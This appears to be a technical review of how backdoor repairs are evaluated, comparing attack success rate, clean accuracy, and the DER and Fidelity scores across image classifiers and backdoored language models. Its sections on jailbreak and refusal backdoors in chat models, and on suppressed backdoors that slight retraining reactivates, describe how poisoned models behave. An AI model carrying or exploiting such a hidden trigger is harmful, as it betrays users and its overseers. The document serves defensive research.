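A clean model sometimes gives the target reply too, and *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025) measured how often. The benchmark covers eight attacks and seven defences for language models, and reports ASR with and without the trigger. The table compares the original models with versions that have a text backdoor named after *BadNets*, using only prompts that contain the trigger.

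| Model | Refusal, clean | Refusal, backdoored | Jailbreak, clean | Jailbreak, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.21% | 94.50% | 26.32% | 87.88% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.13% | 91.50% | 15.79% | 90.91% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.25% | 91.59% | 31.65% | 86.87% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.25% | 92.10% | 83.21% | 89.80% |

For refusal backdoors, the clean rate is close to zero, so almost any remaining attack success is due to the backdoor. For jailbreaks, a repair that perfectly restored the original Mistral model would still leave an ASR of about 83%. Requiring an ASR below 20% would therefore mean requiring the repaired model to be safer than it was before the attack.

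The same backdoored Mistral model complied with 57.92% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent, far fewer than the clean model. The attack training probably made it safer on those requests, because the training data paired trigger-free harmful requests with refusals. Adding the trigger raises the backdoored model's compliance by 32 percentage points, which measures how much the trigger controls the model. Its compliance with the trigger is only 7 points above the clean model's, and this smaller gap measures how much extra harm the attack has made possible.

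*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a similar comparison, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. One jailbreak-type backdoor in LLaDA-8B had an ASR of 89%, and the model complied with 18% of the same harmful prompts without the trigger. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's own tendency to comply. For the same backdoor in Dream-7B, the figures were 87% and 3%.

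Rates without a defence also need checking. In the *BackdoorLLM* table of defence results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the five jailbreak rates without a defence average 96.14%, but those given elsewhere in the paper average 84.24%. The five rates in the defence table are identical to the paper's rates for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, so the table most likely contains a copying error.

The error affects how effective the defences appear. Fine-tuning on clean examples left an average ASR of 83.82%, and CROW, a repair that trains the model's layers to behave consistently, left 85.62%. These look like small improvements on 96%, but if the real starting point was 84%, neither repair helped. Li and colleagues write that some defences raised the ASR, which fits the lower figure better. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes, reduced the ASR to 42.22%, still above the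 clean model's 26.32%.

Competitions sometimes define success more loosely. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* describes a text-generation track in which entrants submit the repaired model's replies. It defines ASR as the share of poisoned inputs that trigger malicious behaviour. That definition could cover a paraphrased refusal, but the score depends on how the organisers recognise malicious behaviour.

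### Measuring ordinary usefulness

A classifier can be scored on clean accuracy, but most requests to a language model have no single correct answer. One substitute is a benchmark with fixed answers. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after each defence. The scoring is objective and easy to repeat. However, MMLU only requires a model to choose an option, so a model could keep its score while writing rambling answers or refusing ordinary requests.

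Having a judge rate a model's written answers is closer to testing it in normal use. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* used GPT-4o to rate the helpfulness of replies to MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, from 0 to 10. An average rating can hide serious damage in a narrow area. If every answer scored 8 before a repair and the repair lowered one in twenty to 0, the average would fall only to 7.6.

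Li and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It misses some kinds of damage completely. One of their defences changes only the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. For refusal backdoors they chose 3.0, the highest value they tried, and the average ASR fell from 84.09% to 18.05%. Most models write text that makes little sense at that temperature, which would be enough to break up a fixed refusal. Yet the perplexity was the same as without a defence, to two decimal places, for all five attacks. Presumably they calculated it on existing text, where the temperature has no effect. A judge reading the model's replies to ordinary prompts would have been a better test.

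*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) measures capability and safety separately. It also reports KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to possible next words and is zero when those probabilities are identical. KL divergence can reveal changes that no benchmark question covers, but it doesn't show whether they improved or worsened the replies.

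Kim and colleagues' separate safety test showed that removing only the internal direction behind a backdoor made the model more likely to give harmful replies. That direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so their method, NEEDLE, preserves the refusal directions while removing the backdoor. A general-knowledge test such as MMLU would probably miss the increase in harmful replies because it contains few requests that a model should refuse.

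## Measuring the accuracy that a repair costs

A repair changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary inputs, so it often lowers clean accuracy. If A is the clean accuracy before the repair and B the clean accuracy afterwards, testers can give the loss in two ways:

Loss in percentage points = A − B

Loss as a share of the original = (A − B) / A

The two are nearly equal on an easy dataset but differ on a hard one. The table subtracts 5 points from the undefended accuracies that Wu and colleagues measured on GTSRB (traffic signs) and Tiny ImageNet.

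| | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 98.11% | 57.81% |
| Accuracy after losing 5 points | 93.11% | 52.81% |
| Loss as a share of the original | 5.1% | 8.6% |
| Increase in the number of errors | 265% | 12% |

The Tiny ImageNet model loses a larger share of its accuracy than the traffic-sign model. But a user would notice the loss more with the traffic-sign model, because it makes almost four times as many mistakes as it did before the repair.

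A loss in percentage points can also understate the damage to a model that had low accuracy to begin with, since it can't lose more than it had. When the DBR repair took a Tiny ImageNet model from 37.80% to 0.70%, the loss was 37.1 points, or 98% of the original accuracy. A traffic-sign model that lost 37.1 points would still get 61% of signs right. Among combined scores, DER subtracts the loss in points, while Fidelity uses the share of accuracy kept. Readers can calculate either figure if a paper reports accuracy before and after the repair.

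### Which model to compare with

The baseline accuracy can come from the backdoored model or from a clean model trained the same way. Pang and colleagues use "clean accuracy drop" to mean the difference in accuracy between a clean model and a backdoored one when they score an attack, and the difference before and after the defence when they score a defence.

The choice of baseline matters when the attack itself lowered accuracy. In the experiments that Abad and colleagues ran for their survey, VGG-19 reached 72.44% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without an attack but averaged only 51.65% with the WaNet backdoor. If a repair left accuracy at 51.65%, the measured loss would be zero relative to the backdoored model but 20.8 points relative to the clean one.

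A repair can appear to improve accuracy when the repaired model is compared with the backdoored one. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, tested fine-pruning on a CIFAR-100 model with an Input-Aware backdoor, whose trigger varies from image to image. Accuracy rose by 5.17 points, from 63.57% to 68.74%. Before repair, their models with two other backdoors had accuracies of 66.39% and 69.72%, so the extra training may only have restored accuracy lost to the attack. Checking whether the recovery was complete would require a comparison with a clean model.

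If the baseline is a clean model, any accuracy lost to the attack is counted as lost to the repair. The owner of a downloaded model usually has no clean version to compare it with, and a tester who trains one may train it badly. On ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Abad and colleagues' ResNet-18 models averaged 57.72% accuracy without an attack and 65.15% with the *BadNets* backdoor. For the other three model designs, no attack changed accuracy by more than 1.4 points, so something probably went wrong in training the clean ResNet-18 models. Measured against them, a repair that lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by 7 points would appear to cause no loss.

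Reporting accuracy for the clean, backdoored and repaired models separates the loss caused by the attack from the loss caused by the repair. If the clean model scores 76%, the backdoored model 74% and the repaired model 71%, the attack lowered accuracy by 2 points and the repair lowered it by another 3.

### Repairing a model that has no backdoor

Owners who repair models as a precaution will repair some clean ones too. To measure how much accuracy these clean models lose, a tester runs the repair on clean models with the same settings.

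Pang and colleagues tested repairs on a clean CIFAR-10 model that scored 95.4%. Adversarial retraining lowered its accuracy by 11.1 points, and lowered the accuracy of models with backdoors by 10.4 to 11.4 points. Fine-pruning lowered the clean model's accuracy by 0.1 points. If one in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, an owner who adversarially retrained all of them would lose about 11 points of accuracy on each of the 99 clean models to repair one.

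*LoRA as Oracle* reports larger accuracy losses for two other repairs. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to imitate the copy's attention patterns. I-BAU looks for disturbances that mislead the model and trains it to resist them. On clean CIFAR-10 models, these repairs lowered accuracy by between 20 and 31 points on average, and one model ended with accuracy below 10%, worse than guessing. The paper's own defence, LoRAcle, repairs only the models it flags, so its false alarms lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over all the clean models tested.

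Abad and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 15 defences, five attacks, four model designs and three datasets. They doctored between 0.5% and 20% of the training data, and also ran the defences with no doctored data. The 2,798 runs they counted as successful took more than 170 days of computing. The table gives the average clean accuracy for some of the defences when there was no attack. The first row is the mean accuracy of the four designs with no defence.

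| Defence | When it acts | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| ABL | During training | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| NAD | After training | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | After training | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Metasift | Before training | 12.6% | 70.9% |
| AIBD | After training | 3.6% | No result |

On ImageNet-1K, four of the ten defences with results left models with an accuracy below 2%. NAD left them with 0.1%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Although these models had no backdoor, their average attack success rate after NAD was 50%, perhaps because about half of the ruined models gave the target label for every image.

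The experimenters ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimated several defences. The 3.6% for AIBD therefore doesn't prove the method can't work on CIFAR-100. Metasift did badly on CIFAR-100 but well on the harder ImageNet-1K, which also suggests the settings caused the poor results. But an owner who downloads the code and runs it on a new dataset could ruin a model in the same way.

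Differences of a few points in the table mean little, because the averages leave out runs that failed. Without a defence, one of the four designs scores 91% on CIFAR-100 and another scores 72%, so a few missing runs can shift an average noticeably.

A repair method that preserves accuracy on clean models may still lower it on backdoored ones, so both need testing. ABL, which tries to isolate doctored training images and make the model unlearn them, didn't lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 when no images were doctored. Its clean accuracy was 53.1% when 5% of the training data was doctored and 17.9% when 20% was.

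### The trade-off between accuracy and attack success

Most repairs have a setting that controls how strong the repair is, such as the number of neurons to remove or the learning rate. A stronger repair usually lowers both ASR and clean accuracy. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the setting is a threshold for removing neurons. At a threshold of 7, ASR fell from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy fell by 1.7%. At a threshold of 6, ASR fell to 42.99%, but the loss in clean accuracy was larger.

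Wu and colleagues found that the settings of three pruning repairs very strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy. NAD lost a lot of accuracy when they made the imitation step too strong, but it couldn't remove the Blend backdoor when that step was weak. The setting they varied for I-BAU made little difference.

A single pair of numbers therefore describes one position of the dial. A fair comparison of two repairs needs the whole curve, with ASR measured at several levels of accuracy loss. Suppose two repairs give these results:

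| Accuracy lost | ASR after repair A | ASR after repair B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40% | 25% |
| 3 points | 12% | 15% |
| 8 points | 2% | 10% |

Repair B is better for an owner who can accept losing only 1 point of accuracy, and repair A is better for one who can accept losing 3 or more. A paper comparing A at its strongest setting with B at its weakest would report ASRs of 2% for A and 25% for B, which would make A look far better.

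A very small accuracy loss can also mean that the repair was applied weakly. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports a loss of at most 0.2% for the repair it introduced. The repair stopped most of the targeted attacks completely, but an attack meant to cause any wrong answer on traffic signs still succeeded 29% of the time, down from 99%.

A repair that lowers accuracy more doesn't always leave a lower ASR. LoRAcle makes a model unlearn the link between a reconstructed trigger and a suspected target class. For one *BadNets* backdoor, applying this to only the true target class lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and left an ASR of 3%. Applying it to all ten classes lowered accuracy by 17.4 points and left an ASR of 5%.

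### Accuracy budgets

One way to compare repairs is to set the same limit on how much accuracy each may lose, then measure how far each lowers the ASR. An owner can also use this limit to decide when to stop a repair, since checking accuracy requires only clean data. *LoRA as Oracle* sets the limit at 5 points below the starting accuracy, and LoRAcle keeps no version of the model that falls further during a repair. This is why even its worst false alarm lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points.

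The paper describes this limit as applying everywhere, but one of its repairs lowered a model's accuracy from 52.0% to 38.0%, so the limit can't have applied there. A limit in percentage points is also looser for a weak model, because five points are 9.6% of an accuracy of 52% but 5.2% of an accuracy of 97%.

A limit on lost accuracy can distort a comparison if only one method has to keep to it. Averaged over the paper's backdoored models, LoRAcle left an ASR of 19.9% and a clean accuracy of 78.2%, while I-BAU left 8.3% and 54.6%. I-BAU evidently didn't have LoRAcle's 5-point limit. Each result is only one point on that method's trade-off curve between ASR and accuracy, so the two results don't show which method would have the lower ASR if both could lose only 5 points of accuracy.

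Song and colleagues reversed the rule. For each repair, they chose the setting with the highest clean accuracy among those that brought the ASR to 10% or less. This makes accuracy losses easier to compare, but only a tester who knows the trigger can apply the rule. Under either rule, choosing the setting on the test data makes the result look better than it is.

### Losses that the average hides

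Even with the setting chosen this way, Song and colleagues found severe damage to individual classes. They calculated each class's loss as its accuracy before the repair minus its accuracy after, counting any gain as a loss of zero. The largest of these losses is the "worst-class loss". They also averaged the losses of the worst-hit fifth of the classes to show whether the damage was widespread.

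ANP, a repair that removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance, lowered the overall accuracy of a CIFAR-100 model with a *BadNets* backdoor by 1.91 points, but one class lost 52 points. With 100 equally sized classes, a 52-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.52 points, and gains in other classes can hide it completely. D3, a repair that pushes the weights away from their backdoored values, lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of the Input-Aware model to 0.05% and raised its overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three runs.

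Part of any worst-class loss is due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair does no real harm but randomly changes whether the model is right or wrong on 20 images in each class. A class's accuracy would typically move by about 4.5 points, and the worst of the 100 classes would lose about 11. A loss of 10 points could therefore be due to chance, but losses of 25 or 52 points are too large to explain this way.

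The class that lost 52 points was the attacker's target class, so some of the fall in ASR may have come from the model predicting that label less often, even for images that belonged to that class. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst hit. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes, so a tester has to check every class after each repair.

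### Running time

A repair also takes computing time. On one graphics card, Pang and colleagues needed about 17,000 seconds (4.7 hours) per model for adversarial retraining and 2,100 seconds (35 minutes) for fine-pruning. A filter such as STRIP has to run on every input. STRIP took 0.18 seconds per image, so after about 94,000 images it would have used more time than adversarial retraining. Pang and colleagues consider the running time of most defences marginal, but they worked mainly with small datasets. Abad and colleagues, who also used ImageNet-1K, found that AIBD and two other defences did not always finish within ten hours. About 5% of the papers in their survey report running time. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the time needed without the defence, on the same hardware.

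## Single scores that combine attack success and accuracy

When one repair leaves a lower attack success rate (ASR) and another keeps more accuracy, there is no obvious way to rank them. Many papers and leaderboards therefore combine the two measures in a single score. The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) adds the fall in ASR and subtracts the fall in clean accuracy. Fidelity, which the TrojAI program used, multiplies the relative fall in ASR by the share of accuracy kept. The choice of score matters most for repairs that badly damage the model, because a repair that makes the model useless can have a higher DER than one that partly worked.

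### The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER)

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, introduced DER to help judge FT-SAM, their method of fine-tuning a model so that its unusually large weights shrink. The formula is:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1] / 2

Each fall is the backdoored model's value minus the repaired model's, written as a fraction. If ASR or accuracy rises, the fall is negative and the "max" replaces it with zero. Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100.

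Two of the paper's CIFAR-10 results show how the formula works. Against SIG, the wave-pattern attack, ABL lowered ASR from 97.87% to 0.00% and accuracy from 84.49% to 48.06%. Its DER is [0.9787 − 0.3643 + 1] / 2 = 0.8072, which the paper prints as 80.72. Against LF, an attack with a low-frequency trigger, Neural Cleanse left accuracy unchanged at 93.01% and ASR unchanged at 99.06%, so its DER is 0.5.

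The possible range depends on the model's accuracy and ASR before the repair, shown in the table as A and S. The last column uses the values for the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10, where A is 91.82% and S is 93.79%.

| Result of the repair | DER | BadNets on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ASR falls to zero, accuracy stays the same | (1 + S) / 2 | 0.97 |
| Nothing changes | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| ASR stays the same, accuracy falls to zero | (1 − A) / 2 | 0.04 |

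Doing nothing scores a DER of 0.5, so a DER that looks good can describe a weak repair. If an attack started at 100% success, a repair that didn't reduce accuracy but left the trigger working half the time would score 0.75. Plain fine-tuning averaged 0.78 over the ten CIFAR-10 attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested, while leaving an average ASR of 38.81%.

A weak attack also limits how high a repair can score. The all-class version of the *BadNets* attack had an ASR of only 27.81% on Tiny ImageNet, so no repair could score above 0.64. FT-SAM lowered that ASR to 2.09% and scored 0.61. If the attack had started with an ASR of 99%, a repair with the same score and small loss of accuracy would have left the ASR at about 73%.

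### Equal weights and clipped gains

In the DER formula, a one-point drop in accuracy cancels a one-point drop in ASR. ABL's result on SIG therefore has the same DER as a repair that kept all of the model's accuracy but left an ASR of 36.43%. An owner's choice between the two would depend on how often triggers appear and how much damage they do. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger, a point of accuracy accounts for about 1,000 times as many errors as a point of ASR, so equal weights make sense only if a successful attack is about 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary error. That could be reasonable for a face-recognition lock, but it is hard to justify for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

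Zhu and colleagues count any rise in ASR or accuracy after a defence as zero because, they write, such rises are rare. However, FT-SAM raised accuracy for four of the ten attacks in their main CIFAR-10 results. The largest gains were for SIG and CLA, which had left the models with an accuracy of only about 84.5%.

Clipping changed the ranking for CLA, an attack that adds triggers without changing any labels. ANP, the pruning repair, left accuracy at 82.55% and ASR at 0.18%. FT-SAM left ASR at 3.52% but raised accuracy to 90.72%. ANP has the higher DER, 0.989 against 0.982, because clipping discards the 6 points of accuracy that FT-SAM added. Without clipping, FT-SAM would have scored 1.013 and ranked above ANP.

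DER also depends on correct starting figures. Zhu and colleagues' main table gives the SIG model a starting accuracy of 84.49%, but two later tables give 92.65% and list SIG's original figures under the next attack, SSBA, probably because a column was shifted. As a result, the same ANP repair of the SIG model scores 0.50 in the main table and 0.46 in a later one. Readers can find this mismatch only because the paper prints accuracy and ASR next to every DER.

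*TARE* (2026) found that the WaNet and BPP baselines on BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard came from training runs that never reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Clean models trained this way reached about 91.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% to 93.9% for clean models trained like those for five other attacks. A repair that includes further training might recover the missing 2 points and so hide 2 points of real damage, which would otherwise lower DER by about 0.01. All repairs of one model share its baseline, so the bias mainly distorts comparisons between attacks. Clipping can also hide the difference between two repairs if both end above a baseline that is too low.

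### Where DER is used

Wu and colleagues adopted DER for BackdoorBench, which probably explains much of its spread. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), which introduced the D3 repair, lists DER as one of three main metrics, alongside accuracy and ASR. *TimeGuard* (2026) adapts DER to time-series forecasting models, which have no accuracy or ASR. The adapted score instead uses relative changes in the forecasts' distance from the true values on clean inputs and from the attacker's pattern on triggered ones.

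*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) also uses DER, but its printed formula swaps ASR and accuracy and misplaces a bracket. A perfect repair would score −1 under that formula. The scores in the paper's tables fit the original formula, so only the printed definition seems to be wrong.

Abad and colleagues sort the metrics from 183 papers into task performance, detection and running time, and none of the metrics they name combines attack success rate with accuracy.

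### The DER of a ruined model

Suppose a repair leaves a model that gives the same answer for every image, and that this answer isn't the attacker's target. The ASR is 0%. Accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10, because one image in ten happens to belong to the class that the model always names, and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Zhu and colleagues didn't test such a model, but its DER follows from their starting figures for the *BadNets* attack:

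CIFAR-10: [0.9379 − (0.9182 − 0.10) + 1] / 2 = 0.56

Tiny ImageNet: [0.9990 − (0.5612 − 0.005) + 1] / 2 = 0.72

In both cases, the ruined model scores higher than the untouched one. Its score is higher on Tiny ImageNet because the original model was right only 56% of the time and so had less accuracy to lose.

The ruined model would average about 0.67 over the eight attacks in the Tiny ImageNet results, higher than the 0.626 averaged by I-BAU, a real defence in the same table. I-BAU left most of the attacks working, with an average ASR of 60.54%, but its models kept an average accuracy of 52.42%, down from 56.35%. Against the LF attack alone, the ruined model would score 0.72 and beat seven of the nine defences that Zhu and colleagues compared.

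Real repairs sometimes do this much damage. In Pu and colleagues' tests, DBR's repair of the *BadNets* model on Tiny ImageNet left it with an accuracy of 0.70%, but the repair would have a DER of 0.80.

A model that always predicts the target class gets a very low DER. In Iwahana and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, CLP left a model with the WaNet backdoor at 10.23% accuracy and 100% ASR, so the model evidently labelled almost every image as the target class. Its DER was 0.08. A model that always predicted some other class would be just as useless as a classifier, but its DER would be 0.58.

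Low starting accuracy on hard datasets also raises the DER of repairs that do only part of this damage. On Tiny ImageNet, CLP lowered the accuracy of Iwahana and colleagues' *BadNets* model from 61.98% to 35.09% and its ASR from 99.97% to 0.25%. CLP kept 57% of the original accuracy, the same share that ABL kept in the SIG example. Both repairs stopped nearly all attacks, but CLP has a DER of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for ABL.

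Wu and colleagues found that most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the three other datasets in BackdoorBench. Since the formula subtracts less for lost accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, the lower scores are probably due to attacks that still worked after the repair or were weaker to begin with.

### Fidelity and the TrojAI leaderboard

TrojAI's repair score is a product. Reese and colleagues define it as:

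Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair halves the ASR from 90% to 45% and lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, its Fidelity is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. A repair that changes nothing scores 0 on a backdoored model, because the first factor is zero. For language models, the testers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

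Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × MMLU after / MMLU before

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. If the model scored 59% before the repair and can only guess after it, the second factor in Fidelity is still 0.25 / 0.59, or 0.42. A repair that destroyed the model's knowledge and stopped every attack would therefore have a Fidelity of 0.42, the same as one that kept all the knowledge and removed 42% of the attack success.

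The leaderboard for TrojAI's language-model repair round has two entries close to this guessing level. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the round used 21 hidden test models built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. The testers aimed for an ASR of about 50%, 80% or 95% in the backdoored models and allowed an hour of computing per model. The table lists the seven entries in order of Fidelity. ASR is averaged over the backdoored models, and MMLU over all models.

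| Rank | ASR after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.520 |
| 2 | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.507 |
| 3 | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.455 |
| 4 | 77.3% | 58.9% | 0.447 |
| 5 | 75.5% | 55.4% | 0.418 |
| 6 | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.298 |
| 7 | 58.3% | 23.4% | 0.224 |

The winning entry left the triggers working 66.3% of the time on average, which seems inconsistent with its Fidelity of 0.52. No model can start with an ASR above 100%, so a model's relative fall in ASR can't exceed 1 minus its final ASR. The same limit holds for the averages, so the average relative fall is at most 34%, and Fidelity on the backdoored models can't be much above 0.34.

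The rest must come from clean models. These have no backdoor to remove, so Reese and colleagues set the first factor to 1 and score them only on how much of their MMLU accuracy they keep. The leaderboard also gives separate MMLU averages for backdoored and clean models, which are consistent with the overall average if 12 of the 21 models had backdoors and 9 were clean. An entry that returned every model unchanged would then score 0 on the 12 backdoored models and 1 on the 9 clean ones, for an average of 9/21, or 0.43.

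The winning entry scored only 0.09 higher than leaving the models unchanged, and three of the seven entries scored lower. An entry that stopped every attack but reduced every model to guessing would score about 0.42, level with fifth place.

The third entry hardly changed MMLU, so its 59% is a fair estimate of the starting score. A rough calculation from that estimate suggests that the winner lowered the ASR of the backdoored models by about 18% of its starting value, and the sixth entry by about 48%. The sixth entry ranks far behind on Fidelity because its models answered MMLU questions no better than chance. That order seems right, but the scores alone don't show that the sixth entry removed more of the attack.

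### Adding compared with multiplying

The table gives both scores for the two CIFAR-10 repairs from Zhu and colleagues and for the ruined Tiny ImageNet model.

| Repair | Accuracy | ASR | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse on LF | 93.01% → 93.01% | 99.06% → 99.06% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| ABL on SIG | 84.49% → 48.06% | 97.87% → 0.00% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Always the same non-target class | 56.12% → 0.50% | 99.90% → 0.00% | 0.72 | 0.01 |

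With a sum, a large fall in ASR can make up for the loss of almost all accuracy. Fidelity is a product, so it is close to zero whenever one of its factors is. This makes it better at exposing a classifier that has lost its accuracy, provided that chance accuracy is low. Chance accuracy is 0.5% with 200 classes, but 25% with the four options of MMLU.

Dividing by the starting values also makes Fidelity easier to compare across attacks. A repair that halves the ASR without reducing accuracy has a Fidelity of 0.5, whether the ASR started at 50% or 95%. Its DER would be 0.63 in the first case and 0.74 in the second.

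Reese and colleagues' formula doesn't clip gains in accuracy, so Fidelity can exceed 1. FT-SAM's repair of the SIG model, which raised accuracy from 84.49% to 91.16% and left an ASR of 0.80%, would have a Fidelity of 1.07. If a repair raises the ASR, the first factor in the product is negative, so losing accuracy improves the score. For example, if the ASR rises from 50% to 75%, a repair that keeps all of the accuracy scores −0.5, while one that keeps a tenth of it scores −0.05.

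### Ways to correct a single score

Despite these faults, a single score has practical uses. Competitions need one to rank their entries. Wu and colleagues had to reduce each of BackdoorBench's many attack-defence pairings to one number to show them in a heat map. Tuning a repair automatically also requires one quantity to maximise, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses DER this way to choose the setting at which it reports results.

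Subtracting chance accuracy works well for Fidelity. If the second factor is (MMLU after − 0.25) / (MMLU before − 0.25), the sixth entry's score on the TrojAI leaderboard falls from 0.298 to almost zero. The second entry, which lost about 7 points on MMLU, drops from 0.507 to roughly 0.45, about the same as the third entry.

The same subtraction doesn't change DER, because taking 0.1 from the accuracy both before and after the repair leaves the difference the same. The tester also has to divide by the starting values, much as *TimeGuard* uses relative errors. Dividing the fall in ASR by S and the fall in accuracy by A minus chance gives the ruined model a score of 0.5 on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, so it no longer beats the untouched model but still ties with it. ABL's score on SIG drops from 0.81 to 0.76.

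**Replacing ASR with recovery accuracy** gives another correction. Wu and colleagues define a "robust improvement rate" (RIR), which has the same form as DER but adds the gain in recovery accuracy instead of the fall in ASR:

RIR = [max(0, gain in recovery accuracy) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

On Tiny ImageNet, a model that gives every image the same label would classify almost no triggered images correctly, and its RIR would be about 0.22, well below the 0.5 for doing nothing. But the highest possible RIR depends on how hard the dataset is. If a model starts at 56.12% accuracy and a perfect repair brings triggered images up to the same level, its RIR is only about 0.78. Wu and colleagues define RIR but use DER for their overall comparison.

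**A limit on lost accuracy** would exclude both the ruined model and ABL's result on SIG, but whether results close to the limit pass depends on where the tester sets it. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM lowered accuracy by 3.49 to 4.98 points across eight attacks. It would pass against all eight with a limit of 5 points, but against only three with a limit of 4. ABL, which has the second-highest average DER in that comparison, lost more than 5 points against all eight, so it would fail with either limit.

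**Reporting accuracy and ASR separately** avoids these choices. With both values from before and after the repair, a reader can calculate DER, Fidelity or any weighted version, but can't recover those four numbers from a single score. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports an average DER of 0.97 for its best variant. If the attacks started at 100% ASR, the remaining ASR and the lost accuracy add up to 6 points on average. That could mean accuracy fell 6 points and ASR fell to 0%, or that accuracy didn't fall and ASR is still 6%.

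Song and colleagues would add a third measure, the accuracy kept in each class. Reese and colleagues ranked the entries in their program by Fidelity, but they leave the final decision to the user, who has to set acceptable limits for both attack success and accuracy.

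## Testing whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

Testers measure attack success rate (ASR) by applying the original trigger to the repaired model, without changing the model further. A low ASR shows that the repair has suppressed the backdoor, meaning this trigger now rarely produces the target output. Saying the backdoor has been removed is a stronger claim, because it means the model keeps no more trace of the backdoor than a clean model would have.

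Suppose a road-sign model detects a yellow square in its early layers and maps that signal to "speed limit" in its last layer. A repair that resets only the last layer could reduce the ASR to 0%, but the early layers would still respond to the square. A little further training might make the model label signs with the square as "speed limit" again.

Papers don't always distinguish between suppressing a backdoor and removing it. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, a table headed "Backdoor removal" shows the average ASR falling from 0.95 to 0.01, while the quality of ordinary replies hardly changes. The accompanying text calls this "effective backdoor suppression", which is more accurate because a dormant backdoor would produce the same figures. Song and colleagues also warn that a low ASR doesn't necessarily mean robust removal.

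In 2024, researchers proposed two measures of whether a backdoor remains in a repaired model that has a low attack success rate (ASR). The backdoor existence coefficient compares the repaired model's internal activity with that of the backdoored model and a clean one. Post-purification robustness describes how well a repaired model keeps its low ASR after slight further training.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

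Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, introduced the coefficient. They first find the neurons in the backdoored model that react most to the trigger. Then they run triggered images through the backdoored, repaired and clean models and record what those neurons do in each. For every layer, they compare the models using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two models respond to the images in the same pattern. The coefficient is:

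BEC = average over all layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

S_repaired is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models in a layer, and S_clean is the similarity between the clean and backdoored models. A coefficient of 1 means these neurons respond to triggered images just as they did before the repair, and 0 means they are no more similar to the backdoored model's neurons than a clean model's are.

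Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, S_clean is 0.30 and S_repaired is 0.80, which gives 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.71. In the second, S_clean is 0.60 and S_repaired is 0.50, which gives −0.10 / 0.40, or −0.25. The coefficient is the average, 0.23. Zhu, Liang and Wu give its range as 0 to 1, but it can go below 0 because a layer's value can be negative, as in the second layer. Layers in which the clean and backdoored models are almost identical can also distort it. If S_clean is 0.95 and S_repaired is 0.97, a difference of only 0.02 gives a value of 0.40.

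Zhu, Liang and Wu tested six repairs and plotted the coefficients without giving their values. The coefficient was relatively low for I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, which trains the model on deliberately altered images. It was notably high for FST, which resets the model's final layers and then fine-tunes it. ASR did not reflect this difference. On CIFAR-10, FST left an average ASR of 2.4%, lower than FT-SAM's 4.4% and I-BAU's 6.8%.

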